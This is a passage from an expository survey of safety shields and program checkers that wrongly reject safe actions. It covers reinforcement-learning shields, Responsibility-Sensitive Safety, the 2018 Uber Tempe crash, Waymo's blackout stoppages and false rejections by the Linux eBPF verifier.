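where p is its height and v is its velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore built a grid from energy and velocity instead of height and velocity. A ball in flight now stays in the same energy band, so the grid no longer creates false losses of energy. The number of cells fell from 520,000 to 650, and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

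The 2025 tool gives a similar result. With height and velocity, it used 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds. With energy and velocity, it took 5 seconds and needed 1,300 cells, because it keeps separate cells for a moving ball and a stopped one. A second program then merged neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which left 79 regions without changing any of the shield's decisions.

The coordinates have to suit the problem. If the grid uses energy and height, which seem equally suitable, every cell ends up unsafe, because those two values don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

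Choosing better coordinates for the grid can also make the shield more accurate. Brorholt and colleagues tested a simulated satellite that orbits a centre and must avoid several round obstacles. On a grid of 176,400 square cells, the shield needlessly excluded a large area around the central obstacle. A grid based on angle and distance from the centre removed this error with only 27,300 cells, and the shield took 10 seconds to compute instead of 161.

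They then trained controllers with no shield, a shield on the original grid, or a shield on the transformed grid. All the controllers in the table learned from the original coordinates, so only the shield differs.

| Task | No shield | Original grid | Transformed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, reward (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball, cost (lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
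| Pole balanced on a cart, penalty (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

Compared with using no shield, the shield on the original grid reduced the reward on the satellite task by 30%, while the shield on the transformed grid increased it by a third. Changing the coordinates therefore nearly doubled the reward under a shield without relaxing the safety specification.

For the ball and the satellite, the designers knew from physics which quantities stay constant. They knew of no such quantity for the pole on a cart, so they looked for useful coordinates by experiment. They ran the marking procedure on a coarse grid for only three steps. More steps would have marked every cell unsafe, but the unfinished result showed roughly where the boundaries between safe and unsafe states lay. They fitted a curve to these boundaries and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to it. This reduced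 the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller reduction than for the ball.

### Allowing a limited risk

A shield designed to rule out harm completely can be very restrictive when outcomes are uncertain. On a slippery floor, for example, almost any move near a pit carries some risk of falling in. The specification can instead limit the probability of harm over a whole run.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested how much this changes. In one task, a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained only for reward has a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The table shows the share of this agent's choices that each shield allowed. The classical shield allows no avoidable risk. The margin shield blocks any action that is riskier than the safest one by more than a fixed amount, which doesn't guarantee that the total risk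 stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues built the other two shields from records of the agent's choices and proved that both keep the total risk within the limit.

| Risk limit | Classical | Margin | Built during use | Built in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 93.6% | 96.8% |

At a risk limit of 20%, the agent is safe enough without a shield, so a perfect check would let it act freely. The classical shield blocked 98% of its choices, compared with about 3% and 6% for the two new shields. At 10%, the agent is too risky and the shield has to intervene, so some of the blocked choices are correct rejections.

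The margin shield did well here at the 20% limit, but it failed on a larger drone delivery task with the same limit. It allowed all of the agent's choices there, even though the agent's risk was 24%.

### Why some false rejections are unavoidable

Heck and colleagues proved that, for any risk limit strictly between zero and 100%, there are tasks on which no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every policy that stays within it. More computing power would not help, because the shield can observe only the current run.

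Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms, each with a probability of 50%. In each room it can take a safe action or one that causes a crash, and the specification limits the risk of a crash to 50%. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that crashes in both does not. When the robot is in the first room and the policy chooses the crash action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. A shield that allows the crash action in both rooms lets the unsafe policy through, and a shield that forbids it in either room rejects a policy that meets the specification.

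The designer therefore has to assume something about the situations the robot did not encounter. Assuming the worst gives a pessimistic shield, which preserves the guarantee but was as restrictive as the classical shield in the experiments. Assuming the best gives an optimistic shield, which allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones.

The two shields built from records are a compromise. They start from the classical shield and add one recorded choice at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit even if the agent takes every risk they allow. In the example, the shield could allow the crash in whichever room appears first in the records, but would then have to forbid it in the other. The order of the records matters because an unimportant choice can use up the allowed risk before the shield reaches a more valuable one.

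The version built during use blocks each new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Updating the shield immediately would be more convenient but would break the guarantee, because the shield would then allow the crash in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot could crash every time.

### Letting the agent declare its risks

An agent that states its intentions in advance can avoid this problem. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give every state a risk budget, the highest probability of harm still permitted from that state. With each action, the agent also declares a budget for every state that might follow. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, does not exceed the current budget. Each budget must also be at least the lowest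 risk the agent can achieve from that state.

In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. It can declare 100% for one room and zero for the other, but it cannot declare 100% for both. This now allows both safe policies and rules out the unsafe one. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it concerns shields without information about the agent's intentions for the other room.

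Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the shield still allows the best safe policy if it uses the exact values of the lowest achievable risks. They tested the method with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, on tasks with up to about 100,000 states. It kept the risk within the limits throughout training, and on four grid-world tasks it reached the maximum reward or came very close.

The restriction slowed learning slightly on most tasks, but much more when the agent had to either cross a bridge over lava or go around. The unshielded agent quickly learned to take the direct route, which was too dangerous for the shielded agent.

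This method requires the probabilities that determine safety. *PROSH*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), adapts it for an agent that does not know them. The shield limits the expected cost of unsafe behaviour. It learns from experience how much cost each action will lead to, so the guarantee depends on how accurate these estimates are.

### When the probabilities are estimates

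A shield can also use probabilities estimated from the agent's experience, but uncertainty in the estimates makes it more conservative. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. As the agent gains experience, a program estimates a range for each probability and periodically computes a new shield from these ranges. If the estimated range for an action's risk is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield that uses worst-case estimates blocks the action, even when its true risk is 12%.

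More experience would narrow the range, but the agent gains none from an action that the shield always blocks, so a false rejection can become permanent. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does by picking a random action from the full set in one step out of 20, on average. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes on two of the five tasks. Ignoring the shield makes training more dangerous but leads to a better policy afterwards.

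One task shows how much reward the agent lost because it lacked exact probabilities. The agent must visit a series of checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Each shield is designed to keep the risk of falling in over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
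| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Worst-case estimates, standard method | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Worst-case estimates, with a statistical guarantee | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The first drop in reward, about 10.5 points, comes mostly from making the agent safer, because the unshielded agent earned its high reward by taking risks that almost always ended in an accident. The standard method lost another 11.6 points because it had to work from estimates, and this further loss brought almost no improvement in safety. The shield with exact probabilities also let the agent explore more freely. On another task, the agents with worst-case estimates reached the goal only by a few narrow paths.

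Part of the 11.6 points depends on how often the program updates the shield. The standard method updated it every 1,000 episodes. With updates every 1,500 episodes, the reward rose to 11.02 and the share of unsafe episodes fell slightly, to 3.5%. Updating every 2,000 episodes raised the reward further, to 12.92, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe.

The horizon had an even larger effect. When the shield checked 6 steps ahead, the agent earned a reward of 24.61, but 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 200 steps, the reward fell to 1.24 and the share of unsafe episodes to 1.5%. As with SPICE, worst-case errors accumulate over a longer horizon.

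Worst-case estimates do not always make the agent safer. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the estimated range for its risk was narrow. It had rarely tried safer routes, so their ranges were wider and their worst-case risk looked higher. The shield therefore kept the agent on the imperfect route.

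### Why counting allowed actions is misleading

The simplest measure of permissiveness is the share of actions that a shield allows. Heck and colleagues use a version of it in their comparison. It is easy to compute, but it gives a useless action the same weight as one the whole task depends on.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study teams of agents that each have their own shield, and argue against using this measure as a goal. In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe combination is for both to choose 1, and the team gets the highest reward when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each shield has to ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0.

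Adalat and colleagues solve this with a contract, a set of promises that a program checks together before training. If the second agent promises to choose 0, the first can safely choose either number, so the team has two possible combinations, including the one with the highest reward. If the first agent makes the promise instead, the team still has two combinations, but the highest-reward one is excluded.

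The share of allowed actions can be high even when the shield makes the task impossible. In one test environment, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields cannot assume that the other two agents will stay on their plates, so they block the runner from entering a doorway. The runner can move freely everywhere else but can never reach the goal. With a contract that commits the other two agents to staying, the runner can go through.

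The reward that the agents can still earn is a better measure than a count of allowed actions. The method therefore tries different certified contracts during training and favours those that have recently produced the highest team reward. Agents sometimes earn more under a stricter contract because they learn to work together more easily. In the experiments, agents with contracts earned more than agents with ordinary separate shields wherever both could be used. This supports the method as a whole, but it does not show separately how badly a count of allowed actions predicts reward.

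### What interventions do to learning

Reward after training still combines two effects of a shield, which can remove good policies but can also help an agent find a good one sooner, as in the experiments by Stolz and colleagues. The second effect may be why the satellite did better with the transformed shield than with none.

Changing the shield during training can undo some of what the agent has learned. In the experiments with adaptive shields, reward dropped on three of the five tasks after the first update, because the update changed which actions were available. It recovered as the agent adjusted. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield, to encourage exploration, and tightening it gradually. The shield that Heck and colleagues build during use instead starts strict and blocks fewer choices as it accumulates records, and its guarantee holds throughout.

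An overprotective shield might also be phased out once the agent has learned to behave safely. Penalties for unsafe behaviour during training are not enough to justify this. The unshielded agent in the gravity task received such penalties, and 99.2% of its episodes were still unsafe. Heck and colleagues also trained cautious agents, whose rewards favoured safe choices. This reduced the risk without a shield from 24% to 1.4% on the drone task, but in the corridor the risk stayed at 12.5%.

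If the designer has an accurate model of the environment, a program can calculate the risk of a finished policy directly. The cautious drone agent's risk is well below a 20% limit, yet the shield built in advance blocked 14.5% of its choices. The designer could remove that agent's shield and keep the guarantee, as long as the policy no longer changes and the model remains accurate.

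## Automated driving: worst-case distances and the Uber crash of 2018

The probabilistic shields in the previous section require at least rough estimates of how likely each outcome is. On a public road, outcomes depend on other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and nobody can list everything they might do. Yet people would like a driverless car to meet the simple specification that it should never be in a collision.

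No car can meet a specification of absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a busy motorway with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves, the car in the middle has nowhere to go. It can avoid such positions only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes the same point.

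Test driving is a poor substitute for a proof that an automated car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimate that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Collecting evidence for such a low rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

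### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), changes the specification twice. The first change weakens it to require only that the car never cause a collision. Other people may still crash into the car, and it may assume that they behave reasonably. A computer still cannot check this condition directly, because a harmless-looking action can set off a chain of reactions that ends in an accident much later. A car that can choose among 10 rates of acceleration along the road and 10 across it has 100 options at each step and 10²⁰ sequences over ten steps, not counting the choices of other cars.

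The second change strengthens the specification. RSS replaces "never cause a collision in any possible future" with distance rules that a car can check from the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

The simplest rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. The worst case that RSS considers is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a rate that the rule assumes it can always achieve. The gap must be at least

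d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the rate at which it then brakes, and c is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward before it stops. The derivation assumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front one.

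If the gap falls below d, the rear car has t seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must not set off while the gap is still too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than c. Each time the gap becomes too short, the response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The check therefore needs no horizon. Like Goodall's recovery-based shield, it only has to ensure that one backup plan, here braking, is always available.

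An automated car applies the rules to each nearby car separately and obeys the lowest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of cars, but this method works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered adding a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, but left it out of the basic rules to keep the check tractable. With that duty, a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front, and resolving the conflict would mean analysing all the vehicles together. Another rule requires a car to evade someone else's mistake, but only in ways that keep within its limits towards everyone else.

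### How the assumptions set the price

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. The table shows how this gap changes with the braking assumptions. The last column gives the number of 5-metre cars that can pass along one lane in an hour at the minimum gap. All values are illustrative.

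| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 38.75 m | 2,470 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60.1 m | 1,660 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 102.75 m | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 159 m | 660 |

The assumption about the rear car's brakes alone changes the road's capacity by a factor of about 2.5. Halving the response time to 0.5 seconds reduces the gap in the third row from 102.75 metres to 79.

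Under its assumptions, the formula gives the shortest safe gap. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car responds as slowly as the rule permits, two cars that start at the minimum gap stop just touching. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the rule is both safe and optimal for cars moving along a lane. The false rejections come from differences between the assumptions and the actual cars. A driver who keeps a gap of 60 metres breaks the rule in the third row, even if the car can brake at 8 m/s². The rule also doesn't account for steering into an empty lane, which might make a shorter gap safe.

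Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize this trade-off. The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. A high value of c covers more cases but makes driving more defensive, and with no limit the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They propose that regulators set the values, which could differ between human drivers and machines and between dry and icy roads. A robotic car usually responds faster and brakes more effectively than a human driver, so it can follow at a shorter distance.

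In a related example, they reject as too cautious a rule that would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, because drivers commonly keep much less. By this standard, only the first row of the table is acceptable. The 2018 paper on comfortable trajectories says RSS allows a normal flow of traffic without being overcautious, but this is true only if one assumes good brakes and a fast response. If a car keeps a gap of 103 metres in busy traffic, other drivers will probably pull into the gap, and the car will have to slow down each time.

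Regulators who choose less cautious values restore the flow of traffic but give up part of the guarantee. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies.

RSS treats pedestrians and hidden objects in the same way, by limiting the behaviour a car must allow for. A car approaching a junction where a building blocks the view could never pull out if it had to allow for another car appearing at any speed, so RSS lets it assume a reasonable limit. A pedestrian standing in a residential street might start walking in any direction. With a response time of half a second and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and stopping, the pedestrian can cover 50 centimetres, and the car must be able to stop before it comes that close. But when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late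 for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible, even though the pedestrian is hurt.

### The freezing robot problem

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the idea that a careful driver must never affect anyone else. Under that rule, a car could change lanes only if the gap were large enough for everyone to continue exactly as before, and in heavy traffic it might wait forever.

A robot in a crowd can get stuck for the same reason. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

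A hypothetical robot half a metre wide is in a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people, each 0.6 metres wide, are walking towards it side by side, with 0.8 metres between them and 1 metre between each person and the nearer wall, so the robot has three ways through. It will meet them in three seconds, and its uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.2 metres per second to both the left and the right. By then, each person could be up to 0.6 metres to either side of the predicted position. If the robot has to allow for all these positions, the middle gap disappears and the gaps by the walls shrink to 0.4 metres, which is too narrow for the robot, so no path counts as safe. The growing uncertainty has the same effect here as the accumulating error term in SPICE.

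Better predictions would solve this example, but Trautman and Krause argue that the wider problem has little to do with uncertainty or with how individual people are predicted. Suppose four people fill the same corridor, with their centres 1 metre apart. The gaps between them are only 0.4 metres, so the robot cannot pass even if it knows exactly where each person would walk in its absence. In practice, the two people in the middle would each step 10 centimetres aside and open a gap of 0.6 metres. A planner that predicts each person separately from the robot does not account for people making room for it.

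They solve this by predicting the movements of the people and the robot jointly. The model gives a low probability to futures in which people walk into each other or the robot, and a higher one to futures in which everyone makes a little room. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, extended the model to people with several possible destinations and uncertain walking times, and tested navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds.

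Interval bounds also treat related quantities as independent. A tighter bound on a network is still a proof, but joint prediction depends on the assumption that people will notice the robot, understand where it is going and be willing and able to move. Someone looking at a phone may do none of these, so the robot still has to be able to stop. RSS also assumes cooperation when it lets a car merge in front of another that will have to brake, but it specifies how much braking the merging car may rely on.

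### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data.

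| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
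| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere other than at a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a planned right turn at a junction, not in response to her.

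The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. The system then began "action suppression", which withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

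If the danger remained after the second had passed, the system checked whether braking within its two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. Local police found in tests that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s².

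We can estimate how much these restrictions mattered. Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. The system had already found that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. Suppose the system had also been free to brake just to reduce the impact. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These estimates ignore any mechanical delay in the brakes and the slowing for the turn.)

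The Volvo's own emergency brakes might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The design therefore relied on the operator. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it combined their duties into one job. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

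### Did false alarms weaken the safeguard?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch both the road and the driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. They also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

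The National Transportation Safety Board found that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. It was less critical of the one-second delay. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected, but noted that the delay and the lack of hard braking together reduced the layers of protection.

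Uber's explanation for the delay is good evidence that false alarms led engineers to weaken a safeguard, but this is still an inference, and the investigators did not find that false alarms caused the crash. The explanation also does not establish how often false alarms occurred or how dangerous they were. The fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

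Uber and Volvo said the Volvo's emergency brakes were switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Switching them off is therefore not evidence for the inference.

The false alarms also had a different origin from the false rejections in earlier sections. They came from perception errors, whereas the excess distance in RSS comes from deliberately cautious assumptions. Unlike a sound check, a perception system can miss real dangers as well as report false ones. Uber's software could raise false alarms, and it also took more than four seconds to recognise that a person was walking into the car's path. Holding back its alarms for a second therefore delayed the response to real dangers too.

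So we can't learn from the crash how much is lost by making a specification tractable, but it suggests how engineers may respond when a safeguard interrupts too often. Uber's engineers had the authority to change the design, unlike workers who disable the guards on their machines, so the delay was not a bypass.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed the suppression period, after shortening it in stages and testing the effects. The new system braked even when it could only make a crash less severe, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency brakes could stay on, and put two people in each car again. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, a version of the software from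 September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting the woman.

Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But it was now testing on a single one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. Better perception may have made the suppression unnecessary, or the lower speed may have made emergencies rarer and easier to handle. If the lower speed was the reason, Uber had given up speed to restore the safeguard.

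### Driverless taxis that stop too readily

Some taxis now operate without anyone behind the wheel, so one that stops needlessly may have to wait for remote help. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service in the city until the following evening.

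Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. During the power failure, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

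The check worked well enough while requests for confirmation were rare, but a single event could trigger many at once. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, which suggests many of the waits were unnecessary. To estimate the rate of false rejections, we would also need to know how many cars requested confirmation and how often waiting was correct.

Some of the stopped taxis blocked other taxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car independently. Checking vehicles one at a time, as RSS does, can leave a group of cars stuck even when there is a good reason for each one to stay where it is.

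Waymo, which had designed the check, openly relaxed it after a visible failure. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company announced a fleet-wide software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with improvements to its emergency procedures.

Needless stops also happen without a power failure. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a woman stuck behind two Waymo cars at a traffic light for 50 minutes, who eventually called the police. One anecdote cannot show how common such stops are. A stationary car can also do harm that a rule about collisions does not cover. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency responses, even though the company's data show far fewer serious injury crashes than for human drivers.

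The most severe regulatory action in 2026 concerned the opposite error. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and the regulator cited repeated incidents of this kind. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo responded that nobody was hurt in the Burlingame incident and that it was working with the state to resume service. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that the company then paused freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update to improve how they handle closed lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

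There is no evidence that the more decisive software of December 2025 caused these incidents, which involved different situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the company's difficulties to new situations that its cars have no script for. Making the cars more cautious everywhere could keep them out of some closed lanes but would also leave more of them waiting at junctions they could safely cross.

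## Program checkers that reject safe code: the Linux eBPF verifier and Rust

Uber's and Waymo's engineers could change a safeguard that interrupted too often because they had designed it, but programmers usually can't change the tool that checks their code. If the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite it. The compiler for the Rust programming language also rejects some safe programs, but it lets programmers mark part of their code as exempt from some of its rules.

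The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a mistake in it can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets users add their own small programs to the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor performance. A developer writes the program in C or Rust and compiles it into simple instructions called bytecode. The verifier then analyses the bytecode, and the kernel loads the program only if it passes. According to *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier tries to guarantee that the program stays within its permitted memory, interprets data correctly, releases any locks it takes, fits within a small stack and eventually finishes.

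### Ranges, known bits and paths

An eBPF program keeps its working values in 11 registers of 64 bits each. The verifier keeps a summary of the values each register could hold, rather than running the program on sample inputs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes this summary in detail. It includes four ranges, which give the lowest and highest possible values of the whole register and of its lower 32 bits, each read as a signed and as an unsigned number. It also records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the pattern 01x0, where x is unknown, allows 0100 and 0110, which are 4 and 6.

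Each instruction updates the summary. Adding 10 to a register between 2 and 6 gives a range of 12 to 16. The verifier also uses the known bits to tighten the ranges, so a register between 2 and 6 with the pattern 01x0 must lie between 4 and 6. Branches narrow the ranges further. If a register lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other.

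When the verifier cannot tell which way a branch will go, it must follow both paths. Twenty such branches in a row can produce about a million paths. The verifier skips a path if its earlier analysis covers the same situation. Kernel developers introduced this technique in 2014 and were still extending it in 2025, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025). The verifier also limits how many instructions it will analyse, and the kernel rejects a program whose analysis exceeds this limit, even if every path is safe.

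Ranges cause false rejections for the same reason as interval bounds in neural networks, because they describe each value separately. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that saves two stack traces, which are records of the function calls in progress, in one 800-byte buffer. It writes the first trace at the start of the buffer and stores its length, n. It writes the second trace immediately after the first and allows it at most 800 − n bytes. The second trace therefore cannot extend past byte

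n + (800 − n) = 800.

The verifier has recorded only that n lies between 0 and 800. It computes that 800 − n also lies between 0 and 800, then adds the two upper limits to get 1,600. Since the buffer has only 800 bytes, the verifier rejects the program. But the total can't reach 1,600, because the first trace would have to both fill the buffer (n = 800) and leave it empty (n = 0).

The developer could satisfy the verifier by reserving 400 bytes for each trace. But the program would then cut off a 500-byte trace even when the other trace needed only 100 bytes.

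### Rewriting safe programs

To study how developers respond to false rejections, Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran, for commits (recorded code changes) that dealt with verifier problems. They found 72 in which the original program was safe. The counts below add up to 74, apparently because they include two cases from research projects.

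| What developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a large program | 27 |
| Steered the compiler towards bytecode the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changed the code to help the verifier track values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

The verifier checks the compiler's output, not the source code, so developers have to control what the compiler produces. In one case from Cilium, a networking project, the compiler copied a memory address with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated the address as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it to read memory. Cilium's developers rewrote that step in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it. Many eBPF programs pass the verifier only at one of the compiler's optimisation settings.

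BMC, a program that speeds up the Memcached data cache by answering requests inside the kernel, illustrates the drawbacks of such rewriting. In principle, it needs only two programs, one for incoming traffic and one for outgoing. To stay within the verifier's limits, its developers split it into seven, which pass intermediate results to one another through shared storage. They also had to limit the size of the data that BMC could handle, so satisfying the verifier took extra effort and removed some useful behaviour.

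Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC for their own system, Rex, which has no separate verifier. Their version has 326 lines of Rust, compared with 513 lines of C in the original. Part of the difference may come from Rust's more concise ways of writing loops, although they point out that the eBPF verifier would reject the concise version. The effect on speed was small. On eight cores, the original handled 1.92 million requests per second and the Rex version 1.98 million, compared with 365,000 for Memcached alone.

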